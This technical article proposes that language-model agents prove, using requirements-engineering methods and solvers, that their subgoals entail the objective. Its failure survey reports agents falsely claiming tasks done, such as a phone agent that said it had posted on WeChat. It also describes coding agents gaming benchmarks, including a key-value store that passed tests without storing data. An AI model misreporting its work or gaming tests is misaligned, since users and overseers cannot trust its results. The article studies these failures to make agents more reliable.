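# Entailment-checked goal decomposition for language-model agents

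## Subgoals, objectives and the entailment requirement

Entailment-checked goal decomposition is a proposed rule for AI agents. Like most agents, an agent following the rule splits its objective into subgoals, but it must not start work until a check has shown that the subgoals, together with stated facts about the world, guarantee the objective. The rule comes from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering in which engineers work out what a system must achieve before anyone builds it. Researchers in that field settled the form of the check in the 1990s, using examples such as lifts and train doors.

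### How an agent works through a task

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the actions. The software developer Simon Willison defines agents as programs that "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is anything the surrounding software can do in response to the model's output, such as searching a folder or running a command. The software sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, runs the tool the model selects, returns the result to the model and repeats.

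Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a typical case. *How Claude Code works* describes three phases that blend together: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. If told to fix failing tests, the agent might run them, read the errors, find and edit the relevant files, and run the tests again. It breaks complex tasks into steps and adjusts the steps as it learns more.

Decomposition breaks up the objective and replaces it with subgoals, which are conditions that the agent sets out to bring about. The work on one subgoal is a subtask. Some agents decompose in a separate step with its own prompt. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) includes such a prompt for ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The model must list at least two subgoals in order of dependency, typically finding an object, heating or cleaning it if necessary, and taking it where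 it belongs. It tags a subgoal as atomic if a single action in the game achieves it. Any other subgoal goes to a lower-level planner, which splits it further, down to a maximum depth. The atomic subgoals are called leaf goals, and the agent carries them out and checks them directly.

Much of the checking happens one subgoal at a time. In *SGG-ReflAct* (2026), a method for long tasks, a planner writes the list of subgoals once, before the agent interacts with its environment. On every later turn, the agent names its current subgoal, reflects on its progress in one sentence, and picks an action. The objective stays in the prompt throughout, but the agent measures its progress against the active subgoal, whereas the earlier method ReflAct measured it against the objective. Claude Code's task list, which Anthropic's *Todo tracking* describes, also tracks each item separately. The agent enters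 an item as pending, sets it to "in progress" when it starts, and marks it completed when the work succeeds. The agent can therefore complete every item on a list that omits a necessary one.

By default, Claude Code stops when the model judges the work done. Anthropic also offers a command, /goal, which gives that decision to a second model. The user states a condition, and after each turn the second model reads the conversation and decides whether the condition is met, not yet met or impossible. It doesn't run commands or open files, so it can judge only what the agent has put in the conversation. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable mode. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the text of the goal is both the opening instruction and the criterion for completion. OpenAI advises users to name one objective and one stopping condition before the agent starts.

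Final checks help. UT Austin's course slides *Coding agent fundamentals* report a 2026 experiment in which LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, kept the language model fixed and changed the program around it. This raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, from 52.8 to 66.5 out of 100. The largest gain came from requiring the agent to verify its work before finishing. Previously, it had re-read its own code, decided that it looked fine and stopped. Such checks can also be lost unnoticed. Codex condenses a session when it outgrows the model's context. Vaughan (2026), in *Goal Mode in Codex CLI*, reported that this could remove the audit instructions, after which the agent might treat passing tests as proof that it had met the goal and close it too early.

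### Achieved and sufficient

This routine conflates whether the agent achieved each subgoal with whether the subgoals were sufficient, meaning that achieving all of them would guarantee the objective.

Suppose a shop asks an agent to move its order records to a new database without losing any. The agent copies the records, confirms that the copy matches the original, and points the shop's website at the new database. All three subgoals are achieved, but a customer placed an order between the check and the switch, and that order exists only in the old database. Reviewing whether the agent achieved each subgoal would not reveal the loss, because it achieved all of them.

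A final test of the objective might reveal the problem if it compared the two databases after the switch. That is probably enough for much programming work, because the agent can try again. It is less reassuring when the agent can't undo its actions. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, but Anthropic warns that these copies don't protect remote systems such as databases and deployments. Checking the decomposition has the advantage of happening before any damage is done.

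Requirements engineers treat the two questions separately. In *What are requirements?*, Easterbrook (2004) uses two criteria to verify a system. The program must satisfy its specification, and the specification must satisfy the requirements, assuming that the stated facts about the surroundings hold. His example is a computer that unlocks a door when someone types a valid password. The computer can do this correctly and still let unauthorized people into the building if staff share their passwords. The same software might work well in an office but fail in a care home, where residents tell each other their passwords because they cannot remember them.

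### Entailment

The "had to" in the question about sufficiency refers to entailment. Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every situation where the premises are all true.

A man wants a present to reach his sister's home by Friday. He writes "14 Mill Lane" on the parcel and hands it in at the post office on Tuesday. These two facts do not entail that the present arrives in time, since both could be true while the parcel sits in a depot all week. A possible situation in which every premise is true and the conclusion is false is called a counterexample, and one is enough to defeat an entailment. Two more premises rule out every counterexample: the postal service delivers anything it receives on Tuesday to the address on the label by Thursday, and the sister lives at 14 Mill Lane. The four premises together entail the conclusion, whether or not they are true. If the sister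 moved last month, the reasoning is still valid, but the parcel goes to the wrong house because the last premise is false.

### The satisfaction argument

Axel van Lamsweerde, in *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, calls it an important and often neglected part of the requirements engineer's job to provide arguments of the following form:

R, E, D ⊢ G

The symbol ⊢ means that the right side follows from the left. Van Lamsweerde calls the whole statement a satisfaction argument and takes his examples from a train control system.

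- G is the goal. One goal is that the train doors stay closed while the train is moving. For a language-model agent, G is the objective.
- R stands for the requirements, which are goals that a single component of the new software has to achieve. The train controller, for instance, must keep the doors closed while the measured speed is above zero. An agent's own subgoals, S1, S2 and so on, belong here.
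- E stands for the expectations. These are conditions that some person or system outside the software must bring about, such as passengers leaving the train when the doors open at their destination. The software cannot enforce them.
- D stands for the domain properties, statements of how the world is, whatever the software does. A train is moving if and only if its physical speed is not zero.

The requirement on the controller and the domain property about speed do not together entail the goal. The requirement refers to measured speed, but the domain property is about physical speed, so the argument also needs an expectation that the sensor shows a speed above zero whenever the train's physical speed is above zero. The goal then follows: if the train is moving, its physical speed is above zero, so its measured speed is too, and the doors are therefore closed. Writing the argument out exposes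 its dependence on the sensor.

Goals, requirements and expectations are prescriptive statements of how somebody wants the world to be, and somebody has to make them true. Domain properties describe the world as it is. Van Lamsweerde points out in *From Worlds to Machines* that engineers can negotiate, weaken or replace a prescription but not a description. For example, if a train needs 400 metres to stop, engineers cannot shorten that distance by agreeing on a different figure.

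In *The meaning of requirements*, Michael Jackson (1997) makes the same distinction with two terms from grammar, "optative" for what we wish and "indicative" for what we claim to know. He illustrates it with a lift. The customer wants the car to stop at a floor, but the software can only switch a motor and read sensors. Two facts about the lift connect the software's actions to where the car stops. A floor's sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor goes off. Software that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on will therefore stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the stopping distance were 12 inches, the same software would still meet its specification but would stop the car 3.75 inches above the floor.

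Jackson writes the relation as E, S ⊢ R, where E is the facts about the environment, S is the specification of the machine and R is what the customer wants (van Lamsweerde's G). He insists that this is an entailment, meaning that R follows from E and S as stated, and not an implication. The implication "if E and S, then R" would be another claim about the world, which somebody would have to know. A model that lists its subgoals and adds that together they will achieve the objective has only asserted the implication. To meet the entailment requirement, it would have to derive the objective from those subgoals and the stated facts about the environment.

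In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde requires that the premises be consistent with each other. Contradictory premises entail every conclusion, so without this condition an agent could justify any decomposition by adding a contradictory assumption. He also notes that engineers often have to chain these arguments, so that low-level statements entail a requirement, which in turn helps to entail a higher one. An agent that splits its subgoals further needs the same kind of chain, with an argument at each level.

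### Where the requirement comes from

Pamela Zave recounts that when she and Jackson began working on formal methods for requirements, they found that they could not write meaningful specifications until they had cleared up some basic questions, including what it means to refine a requirement. They published their mature answer in 1997 as "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". The University of Waterloo course notes *Terminology* give its main definitions. A requirement is a property that the customer wants, a statement of domain knowledge is a relevant fact about the environment, and a specification is a wanted property that developers can implement directly and that supports the requirements. Zave says these terms make it possible to determine exactly what it means to complete requirements engineering successfully. The relation between the three has since become textbook material,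 and Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) teach it in *A reference model for requirements engineering* as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula".

KAOS, short for "Keep All Objectives Satisfied", was developed alongside this work. Dardenne, van Lamsweerde and Fickas published an early account of the method in 1993. KAOS arranges goals in a graph, where an AND link splits a goal into subgoals and an OR link offers alternative ways of reaching it. Van Lamsweerde credits the 1993 paper with making satisfaction arguments explicit for splitting goals, but says that the role of assumptions and domain properties became clear only after Jackson's work.

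KAOS calls a decomposition a refinement, and van Lamsweerde sets three conditions for a correct one. In the notation used here:

- Completeness: S1, …, Sn and D together entail G.
- Consistency: S1, …, Sn and D do not contradict each other.
- Minimality: if any one subgoal is left out, the rest no longer entail G.

It is tedious to prove from scratch that each refinement is complete. To avoid this, Darimont and van Lamsweerde (1996) proposed a catalogue of common refinement patterns in *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration*. Researchers prove each pattern once, and engineers can then fill in the details of their own case without repeating the proof.

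A pattern can also reveal a missing subgoal. In one of van Lamsweerde's examples, the goal is that a train on one block of track eventually reaches the next block. An engineer proposes two subgoals: the signal eventually turns to "go", and a train on the block with its signal at "go" eventually moves to the next one. The matching pattern has a third subgoal, that the train waits on its block until it moves to the next. Without it, the train could roll backwards before the signal changes, and both subgoals would hold while the goal failed. With it, the train either reaches the next block at some point or stays where it is forever. It can't stay forever, because the signal eventually turns to "go" while the train is still there, and the train then moves to the next block.

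### The proposal for agents

The entailment requirement allows a language-model agent to act on a decomposition only after a check has confirmed that S1, …, Sn, E, D ⊢ G. For the shop's database, the check would have failed on the original three subgoals, with the late order as the counterexample. One repair is to add a subgoal that the website accepts no orders from the start of the copying until the switch. The argument also needs two previously unstated domain properties, that orders come in only through the website and that nothing deletes them from the new database.

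*Robust, Observable, and Evolvable Agentic Systems Engineering* (2025) is a close precedent among agent designs. It sets out design rules and tests them on Fairy, an agent that operates graphical interfaces. The rules forbid arbitrary decomposition. The knowledge that guides the planner must support the refinement operations of KAOS "to ensure logical completeness", and the planner must assign every new subgoal to a tool, an external service or another agent. However, the paper defines an AND-decomposition as a set of subgoals that all need completing. This makes each subgoal necessary, but completeness in KAOS requires the subgoals to be sufficient together, so a planner could follow the paper's definition and still lose the shop's late order.

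The full requirement is hard to meet for three reasons. First, people state objectives in ordinary language, and someone has to translate them into logic without changing their meaning. This is difficult because, as Jackson observes, even words like "sale" and "payment" mean different things to different speakers. Second, a satisfaction argument can use only the domain properties that someone has written down, so van Lamsweerde describes completeness as relative to what is known about the domain. Third, formalization is expensive. Easterbrook judges that the expense is easy to justify for large safety-critical systems but may outweigh the benefits for many others.

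## How agents complete subtasks and miss the objective

An agent can work through its list of subgoals and still miss the objective in five ways:

- Missing subgoal: the agent never listed something that the objective required.
- Conflict: one subtask undid or undermined the result of another.
- False fact: the agent relied on something about the world that was not true.
- False report: the agent recorded a subtask as done when it was not.
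- Misread objective: the agent pursued something other than what the user wanted.

Several research groups published studies of such failures in 2026. The studies classify the failures differently, and most of the failures they count are subgoals that the agent did not achieve.

### A case of each kind

*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta et al., 2026) provides some of the clearest cases of agents completing subtasks but missing the objective. The researchers trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and calendars. They then compared its runs from before and after training on the 103 tasks, 77 of them software tasks, that it had first failed and later passed. Claude Opus 4.8 identified where each failed run first went wrong, and the researchers checked its reports against the raw logs before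 using a case as an example.

One of the software tasks shows a missing subgoal. The model had to rewrite a component of Element Web, a chat program, and turn some of its methods into separate helper functions. Before the training, the model stopped after confirming that the new helpers were in place, although other files still called the old methods, which no longer existed. After the training, the model also searched for the old calls, replaced them and ran a check.

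In a course-planning task, every course had to be at second-year level. The untrained model wrote this rule down and correctly ruled out a course called STAT1010. Later, while fixing an overloaded semester, it chose STAT1010 as an elective and claimed that all the courses satisfied the rule. *MobileWeave* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate phone apps, describes an agent that had to unfollow all but the latest three accounts in a list on the social network Mastodon. Whenever it unfollowed an account, the button changed to "Follow", and the agent tapped it again, following the account again.

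The same agent also failed a task that required it to email all the flower pictures in a phone's gallery. It searched the gallery for "flower", got no results, concluded that there were no such pictures and stopped. A second model found the pictures by looking at the thumbnails. The agent had relied on a false domain property, that the gallery's search finds every picture of a flower.

He et al. describe an agent that falsely reported completing a task in the messaging app WeChat. The agent had to read a contact's signature and publish it as a post. It read the signature, but then opened the wrong page, tapped an icon that did not lead to the post editor, and claimed that it had posted.

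DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026) illustrates a misread objective with an online shop that gives 10% off orders over $40. The agent might instead apply the discount to individual items that cost more than $40. A customer who buys three $20 items would then save nothing instead of $6.

A subgoal can also look sensible on its own but be wrong for the objective. In an invented example from Ritchie and colleagues, an agent reviews a company's software subscriptions and recommends which to renew, renegotiate or cancel. Converting every contract to a monthly cost makes them easier to compare, but hides that an annual contract renews automatically next week. In one of their real cases, the task was to calculate how often clicks on a homepage led to views of a store. The untrained model divided clicks by store views instead of store views by clicks. When some rates came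 out above 100%, it described this as strange and continued.

### What the benchmarks measure

*DevicesWorld* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 6,140 tasks that involve phones, Linux computers and a simulated smart home. A single task might require a note on a particular phone, a file on a computer and a scheduled action in the home. A program inspects the final state of the devices, and the agent succeeds only if every required condition holds.

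The researchers ran five agents on a fixed selection of tasks, with at most 50 steps per task. Four were models acting directly: GPT-5.5, Qwen3.7-Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The fifth, UFO3, also used GPT-5.5 but first split each task into subtasks for the individual devices. Success rates ranged from 9.5% to 12.5%, though newer models would probably do better. In 58.3% of the failed runs, the agent declared the task complete when it was not. In the rest, it ran out of steps or time.

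Li and colleagues sorted each false declaration into one of five categories. The most common, at 45.1%, was a result that existed but was wrong, such as a spreadsheet with missing fields. In another 25.7%, the agent had worked on all the relevant devices but left conditions unmet on at least two. The rest were omitted subgoals, results in the wrong place, and results the agent never confirmed it had saved.

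UFO3 writes out its subtasks, yet omissions made up 20.4% of its false declarations, a much higher share than for any of the four agents that acted directly. Li and colleagues conclude that explicit decomposition does not by itself ensure that the subtasks cover every requirement. They also caution that UFO3 and plain GPT-5.5 differ in their prompts, histories and interfaces, so the comparison does not show that decomposing a task causes omissions.

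These categories do not correspond exactly to the five kinds. The researchers counted an omission whenever the agent never carried out a required operation. With UFO3, the planner may never have listed the operation, which is a missing subgoal, or the agent on one device may have signalled that it was finished after stating that it had not produced the result, which is a false report. Some of the wrong results may come from inadequate subgoals. An exact value or field name could be paraphrased between the planner and a device, and the agent there could then complete its subgoal as written and still produce the wrong file.

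He et al. tried to separate an agent's ability to do the parts of a task from its ability to combine them. They trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on tasks that each used a single app function. They then selected 253 combined tasks for which the model had completed each part alone in at least six of eight attempts. The model succeeded in 71.3% of its attempts at these combined tasks. On 42 of them, it succeeded at most twice in eight attempts, averaging 9.2%. That average is low partly because the researchers selected those 42 tasks for the model's poor results.

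Next, they trained the model further on 200 combined tasks, in two versions. The goals within a task were independent in one version and linked in the other, with a later step using the result of an earlier one. The table shows how the model did on the 42 difficult tasks, with 336 attempts in each column. Fixed rules, rather than a model, assigned each failure to a single type.

| | Single functions only | Plus 200 independent tasks | Plus 200 linked tasks |
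|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 9.2% | 40.8% | 60.1% |
| Omitted subgoal | 60 | 12 | 13 |
| Acted on the wrong object | 75 | 60 | 30 |
| Carried over the wrong value | 38 | 33 | 20 |
| Failed transition | 126 | 86 | 69 |

In a failed transition, the agent finishes one subgoal and moves on but never reaches the screen where it could start the next. This was the most common failure in all three columns. Practice with several goals at once removed most omissions, but acting on the wrong object became much rarer only after practice with linked goals.

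Most of these failures are failures of execution. A program generated each task from parts that fit together, so every task had a correct decomposition that an entailment check would have accepted. But to pass the check, the subgoals must also state how they are linked. One task was to read an alarm's label and make it the title of a calendar event. The agent found the alarm, wrote the event's name into the alarm's label and never opened the calendar. The subgoals "read the label" and "change the event's title" would not have entailed the objective, because the second doesn't say that the new title must be the label the agent has just read.

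He and colleagues also classified 477 failed runs on two other phone benchmarks, AndroidWorld and AndroidLab, by the error that decided each run. None of these errors was an omitted subtask. Most involved misunderstanding the task, planning badly or failing to find or operate the right button. Omissions may be rare in simpler tasks and become common only when a task requires several separate outputs, as many in DevicesWorld do.

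A large gap between subgoal success and task success can occur even when the subgoals are sufficient. In *LOLPlay*, Yu (2026) tested three models on 36 tasks in League of Legends, a video game that keeps running while the model generates a response. On the nine development tasks, which require a character to gain levels and abilities, the agents achieved 55.5% of the subgoals on average but completed only 23.5% of the tasks. Most of this gap follows from the scoring rule, which counts a task as failed if the agent misses any required subgoal or its timing. The development tasks have about three subgoals each, and three independent subgoals with a 55.5% chance each would all succeed only about 17% of the time. The agents failed these tasks because they did not achieve the subgoals, and a better list of subgoals would not have helped.

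### The database that stopped storing data

Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, recounts a case that the computer scientist Ion Stoica presented at the AI Conference. A coding agent produced a roughly six times faster version of a key-value store, a simple database that saves each value under a key and returns it on request. The new version passed the tests but no longer saved anything. The values in the test data followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated each value when the benchmark requested it. The account is second-hand and does not include the agent's instructions or the tests.

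Lorica explains the failure with two ideas from *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Stoica and colleagues, 2026). The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and the requirements they state. Here, nobody had stated that the database must store whatever values its users supply. The model gap is the difference between the conditions verification assumes and real conditions. The benchmark used predictable values, but real users store values that no formula can reconstruct. Closing one gap would not necessarily have closed the other.

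An entailment check would have helped little if the stated objective was only to make the database faster and pass the tests, because the agent's solution did both. If the objective had also required the database to return the last value saved under each key, the agent's design would have satisfied it only with the extra domain property that every value anyone ever saves follows the pattern in the test data. An engineer who saw that premise written down would probably reject it.

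Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026) describes a similar shortcut in GenDB-V, a database engine that AI agents wrote and that its developers present as formally verified. The engine reportedly runs 22 to 61 times as fast as two established engines, Umbra and DuckDB. Most of the largest gains come from data structures that the agents designed for individual benchmark queries and that the engine computes while loading the data. In a plainer mode, which is about three times faster than the established engines, the agents also built in knowledge of how the benchmark numbers its test data. For example, the code assumes that customer *k* is in row *k* − 1, which helps it avoid much of the work in one query. Unlike the key-value store in Stoica's talk, this code checks its assumption about the data.

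### When the agent meets every subgoal

None of the four 2026 studies isolates cases where an agent meets every subgoal it listed but still misses the objective. DevicesWorld and LOLPlay define success as meeting all the required conditions, so a run that met them all could not count as a failure. MobileWeave derives both the subgoals and its test of the whole task from the same program. Ritchie and colleagues describe runs that come close to this, such as in the Element Web task, but they chose their examples for clarity and state that their sample cannot show how common each problem is. To isolate such cases, researchers would have to record the agent's own list of subgoals, test each one, and then test the objective against a standard not derived from the list.

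The closest measurement comes from a small study by METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI agents. METR reviewed 15 code changes written by agents and estimated how long a person would need to make each one acceptable to the project. The average was 42 minutes. For changes that passed all the human-written tests, the average was 26 minutes, and none needed less than 15 minutes. The original programmers took an average of 1.3 hours to do the same work. Passing the tests was therefore not enough to make a change acceptable, although the tests were not subgoals that the agents had set themselves. The agents are also more than a year old.

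The rest of the evidence is anecdotal. SAM's *828 Tests Passed. The Feature Didn't Work* describes a platform for running coding agents whose developers had merged eight sets of changes, with 828 passing tests and an automated review of each set. But the platform's main feature, submitting a task for an agent to work on, did not work at all. The developers blame a type of failure that component tests cannot catch. Cases like this show that the problem is real, but nobody has measured how often it occurs when agents decompose their own objectives.

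### Which failures an entailment check could reach

In principle, an entailment check could catch missing subgoals and some conflicts. If the Element Web agent had been required to show that its subgoals entailed a working program, a file that still called the old methods would have been a counterexample. For the check to find it, the stated domain properties would have to include that calling a deleted method fails.

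Conflicts are harder to check, because the formulas must include what each subtask changes and which results have to last until the end. The agent would also have to repeat the check whenever it revised its plan. The course planner's first decision about STAT1010, for example, was correct, but a later repair introduced the error.

The check cannot detect the other three kinds. It assumes the stated facts are true, so it would accept the claim that the gallery's search finds every flower, although writing the claim down gives someone a chance to question it. It runs before the work starts, so it cannot verify that the agent publishes the WeChat post. If the agent has misread the discount rule, the check can only confirm that the agent's subgoals achieve the wrong discount.

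## Checking whether subgoals entail the objective

A solver is a program that takes a set of formulas and either finds a situation that satisfies them all or shows that none exists. To check a decomposition, the agent gives the solver the subgoals, the domain properties and the negation of the objective. Any situation the solver finds is a counterexample, because the subgoals are met in it but the objective is not.

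### The procedure

The check has five steps:

1. Write the objective G, the subgoals S1, …, Sn, the domain properties D and any expectations E as formulas.
2. Ask the solver whether the subgoals, domain properties and expectations can all be true together. If they can't, find the contradiction and remove it.
3. Ask the solver for a situation in which all these premises are true and G is false. In symbols, the question is whether anything satisfies S1 ∧ … ∧ Sn ∧ E ∧ D ∧ ¬G, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".
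4. Read the result.
5. If the check failed, repair the decomposition and return to step 2.

Step 4 has three possible results. If the solver finds a counterexample, the subgoals are insufficient. If it shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved that the premises entail G. It may also give no answer, because it runs out of time or because the formulas belong to a logic in which no program can settle every question. The agent then has to treat the decomposition as unconfirmed.

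If the counterexample could really happen, a subgoal is missing. If it could not, the domain properties lack the fact that rules it out, and someone should add that fact after checking that it is true. A bizarre counterexample may also show that a formula does not mean what its author intended.

Van Lamsweerde describes FAUST, a tool that performs this search for KAOS. The user selects particular objects, such as one train and a few blocks of track, and sets a maximum length for the event sequences. FAUST translates the formulas for the solver and translates the result back. Given the incomplete pair of train subgoals from the earlier example, it produced a sequence in which the train goes back to the previous block, which points to the missing subgoal.

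FAUST searches for counterexamples only up to a limited length. If the solver has examined every sequence of up to ten states, there could still be a counterexample with eleven, so the search can find errors in a decomposition but can't generally show that there are none. The alternative is to prove the entailment, for instance with a proof assistant such as Lean. Van Lamsweerde considers theorem proving a heavyweight approach because it requires an expert user and gives little indication of what is wrong when a proof fails.

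### A database migration

This invented example adds times and numbers to the shop's database move. The agent must ensure that every record in the old database at minute 180 is also in the new one. It plans to export the records present at minute 60, import them by minute 150, and switch the website to the new database at minute 180.

In the formulas, Old(r, t) means that record r is in the old database at minute t, and New(r, t) means the same for the new database. File(r) means that r is in the export file. An edited record counts as a new record. The symbol ∀r means "for every record r", → means "if … then", and ↔ means "if and only if".

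- G: ∀r (Old(r, 180) → New(r, 180)). Every record in the old database at minute 180 is in the new one.
- S1: ∀r (File(r) ↔ Old(r, 60)). The file contains exactly the records that were in the old database at minute 60.
- S2: ∀r (File(r) → New(r, 150)). Every record in the file is in the new database at minute 150.
- S3: Live(180). The website uses the new database from minute 180.
- D1: ∀r (New(r, 150) → New(r, 180)). Nothing deletes records from the new database between minutes 150 and 180.

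Suppose the agent skips the entailment check. It exports 1,000,000 records, imports 1,000,000 and switches the website to the new database on time. Each subtask passes its own test. But customers added 200 records a minute to the old database during the 120 minutes between the export and the switch, so the new one is missing 24,000 records.

A solver could have revealed the problem before the export. Asked for a situation in which S1, S2, S3 and D1 are true and G is false, it can return a single record that a customer created at minute 120:

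| Statement about the record | Value |
|---|---|
| Old(r, 60) | false |
| File(r) | false |
| New(r, 150) | false |
| New(r, 180) | false |
| Old(r, 180) | true |

S1 is true because the record is neither in the old database at minute 60 nor in the file. S2 and D1 are true because they apply only to records that are in the file or already in the new database. G is false. The solver doesn't need the shop's number of customers, since one possible late record is enough.

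To repair the decomposition, the agent can add a subgoal that freezes writes to the old database from minute 60:

- S4: ∀r (Old(r, 180) → Old(r, 60)). Every record in the old database at minute 180 was already there at minute 60.

The objective now follows. By S4, any record in the old database at minute 180 was also there at minute 60, so by S1 it is in the file. By S2, it is in the new database at minute 150, and by D1 it is still there at minute 180.

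In this example, a limited search is conclusive. Each premise about records applies to every record separately, and one lost record makes G false. Any larger counterexample would therefore still be a counterexample after removing every record except a lost one. If a solver finds no counterexample with one record, there are none with more.

The repaired decomposition still fails van Lamsweerde's minimality condition, because G follows even without S3. The fault is in G, because someone who wants to move a database presumably also wants the website to use the new one. Adding Live(180) to G makes S3 necessary. G also allows two hours in which the shop takes no orders. If the owner wants to avoid that, G has to rule it out. The agent could then copy the later records in a second export and freeze writes for only the last few minutes.

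### Contradictory premises

The repair also shows why step 2 is necessary. Suppose the agent had recorded another domain property, D2, that customers add records to the old database every minute. D2 was true and harmless under the original plan, but adding S4 makes the premises contradictory, because D2 requires new records after minute 60 and S4 rules them out.

No situation satisfies both S4 and D2, so the solver would find no counterexample to any objective, even that the new database should be empty. Checking first whether the premises can be true together exposes the contradiction. The agent can then replace D2 with the claim that customers try to add records every minute, which is compatible with a database that refuses them.

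This test only requires one situation in which all the premises are true, so subgoals can pass it and still conflict in other situations. *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2003) gives an example from a nuclear power plant, where a safety system injects water if the plant loses coolant. One goal requires the injection signal to be on exactly when the water pressure is below a set level. Another requires the signal to be off during normal start-up and cool-down. The two goals are consistent because the pressure might never fall below that level during those phases, but if it does, the system cannot meet both.

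Van Lamsweerde and Letier resolve the conflict by making start-up and cool-down exceptions to the pressure goal. To find such conflicts in its own plan, an agent would have to check whether the subgoals can all be true whatever happens outside its control, which is harder than checking whether they can all be true in at least one case.

### Why timing matters

The check would have approved the faulty migration if the formulas had left out time. Without the minutes, S1 becomes "the file contains exactly the records in the old database", and S2 becomes "every record in the file is in the new database". Together they entail that every record in the old database is in the new one. This inference is valid, but the file matched the old database only at minute 60.

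A subgoal that the agent achieves may no longer hold at the end. The Sussman anomaly, a puzzle about three blocks, is a well-known example. Block C is on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. A planner that can move one block at a time must stack A on B and B on C. It splits this objective into the subgoals "A is on B" and "B is on C" and pursues them one after the other.

If the planner starts with "A is on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B. It then has to take A off again to put B on C, which leaves A on the table even though the planner has achieved each subgoal once. If it starts with "B is on C", it puts B on top of C, which is still on A, and must dismantle the pile to free A. The solution is to alternate between the subgoals by moving C to the table, putting B on C, and then putting A on B.

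The puzzle comes from Gerald Sussman's doctoral research. *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (Sussman, 1973) presented HACKER, a program that solved problems using a library of procedures and wrote a new one when none applied. Modern planners can interleave subgoals and have no trouble with the three blocks. But an agent that checks off subgoals one by one can still make the same mistake, as the phone agent did when it unfollowed an account and then followed it again.

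Temporal logic can express the difference. KAOS uses the operator ◇P for "P holds in some future state" and □P for "P holds in every future state". In this notation:

- ◇(A on B) and ◇(B on C) do not entail ◇(A on B ∧ B on C).
- ◇□(A on B) and ◇□(B on C) do entail ◇□(A on B ∧ B on C).

The formula ◇□P means that P becomes true at some point and stays true from then on. If ◇□P and ◇□Q are both true, there is a time after which P and Q hold together. The agent must therefore specify in each subgoal how long its result has to last.

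The formulas must also state what does not change. Without D1, the solver could return a counterexample in which an imported record disappears before minute 180. Writing a statement like D1 for everything an action leaves unchanged would be tedious. KAOS avoids most of these statements with a general rule that an operation can change only the variables that its specification lists as outputs.

Other people and programs can change things between two of the agent's subtasks. *Agent Design with Goal Decomposition Trees* (Mermet, Simon and Zanuttini, 2008) addresses this problem in its proof rules. A designer writes a Goal Decomposition Tree to specify an agent's behaviour. Each node has a goal, and an operator determines how the agent carries out the subgoals beneath it. With the operator SeqAnd, the agent pursues two subgoals in order, and both must succeed. The designer must then prove that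 the results of the two subgoals entail the goal above them. This proof can use the earlier subgoal's result only as it concerns variables that nobody but the agent can change.

In one of their examples, an agent has to meet another agent. It estimates the other agent's position and then goes there. The designer can prove that it reaches that position but not that the other agent is still there. The same rule would have exposed the faulty migration. Customers can change the old database, so a proof could not assume that a file that matched it at minute 60 still matched it at minute 180.

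Mermet and colleagues give designers two ways to carry such facts forward. One is to declare a property stable, meaning that it stays true once it becomes true, as D1 does for records in the new database. The other is the operator SyncSeqAnd, which locks selected variables between the two subgoals so that other agents cannot change them. The write freeze in S4 has the same function. Locks can leave agents waiting for each other forever, and the proofs assume that this does not happen.

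### From one decomposition to a whole tree

An agent working on a long task will split some of its subgoals further, which produces a tree with the objective at the top and leaf goals at the bottom. Checking each decomposition separately is enough to guarantee the whole tree, under three conditions:

- For every goal that the agent splits, its subgoals entail it, together with the domain properties and expectations.
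- Every leaf goal is true.
- Every domain property and expectation is true.

If these conditions hold in a finite tree, the objective is true. The proof is by induction on a goal's height, meaning the number of levels below it. A goal of height 0 is a leaf goal, so it is true by assumption. Now suppose every goal of height k or less is true. The subgoals of a goal of height k + 1 have height k or less, so they are all true, and so are the domain properties and expectations. These premises entail the goal, meaning it is true whenever they are, so the goal is true. By induction, every goal in the tree is true, including the objective.

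If the agent misses an objective after every decomposition has passed its check, something else must have gone wrong. In the repaired migration, a lost record could have one of four causes:

- False leaf report: the agent reported that it had frozen writes, but a stock-control program could still add records.
- False domain property or expectation: a nightly clean-up job deleted records from the new database, so D1 was false.
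- Faulty checker: a bug in the solver, or in the program that prepares its input, hid a counterexample.
- Unfaithful formula: every record had an entry in the new database, so G was true as written, but some of the entries were blank.

A missing subgoal is not on this list because a correct check would have rejected the decomposition. A conflict between subtasks counts as a false leaf report. Each leaf goal includes how long its result must last, so the goal is false if another subtask undoes that result too soon. The proof does not include a consistency condition because, if the premises contradict each other, at least one leaf goal, domain property or expectation must be false. Step 2 finds such contradictions before the work starts.

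The guarantee weakens quickly if the leaf reports are only usually right. A tree with four levels of decomposition and three subgoals at each split has 81 leaf goals. If each one independently has a 99% chance of being true, they are all true only about 44% of the time. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a bound for trees in which every node has a separate check. With N nodes and an error probability of at most η at each, the whole result is correct with probability at least 1 − Nη. The errors need not be independent, because the chance of at least one error is never greater than the sum of the individual chances. For this bound to guarantee an overall error of at most 1% in the same tree, which has 121 nodes, each node can be wrong no more than about once in 12,000 times.

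In *Eureka*, Wong, Cui and colleagues (2026) prove a similar theorem for an agent system that works on long scientific tasks. A verifier checks the result of every leaf goal, and a merge verifier checks whether the results of a goal's subgoals fit together. The theorem assumes that no leaf verifier accepts an incorrect result, and that if the subgoals' results are all correct and the merge verifier accepts them, the combined result is correct for the parent goal. It follows by the same kind of induction that the final result is correct. Wong and colleagues stress that completing every subgoal is not enough to complete the parent goal, and say that the merge condition is easy to leave out when building a system.

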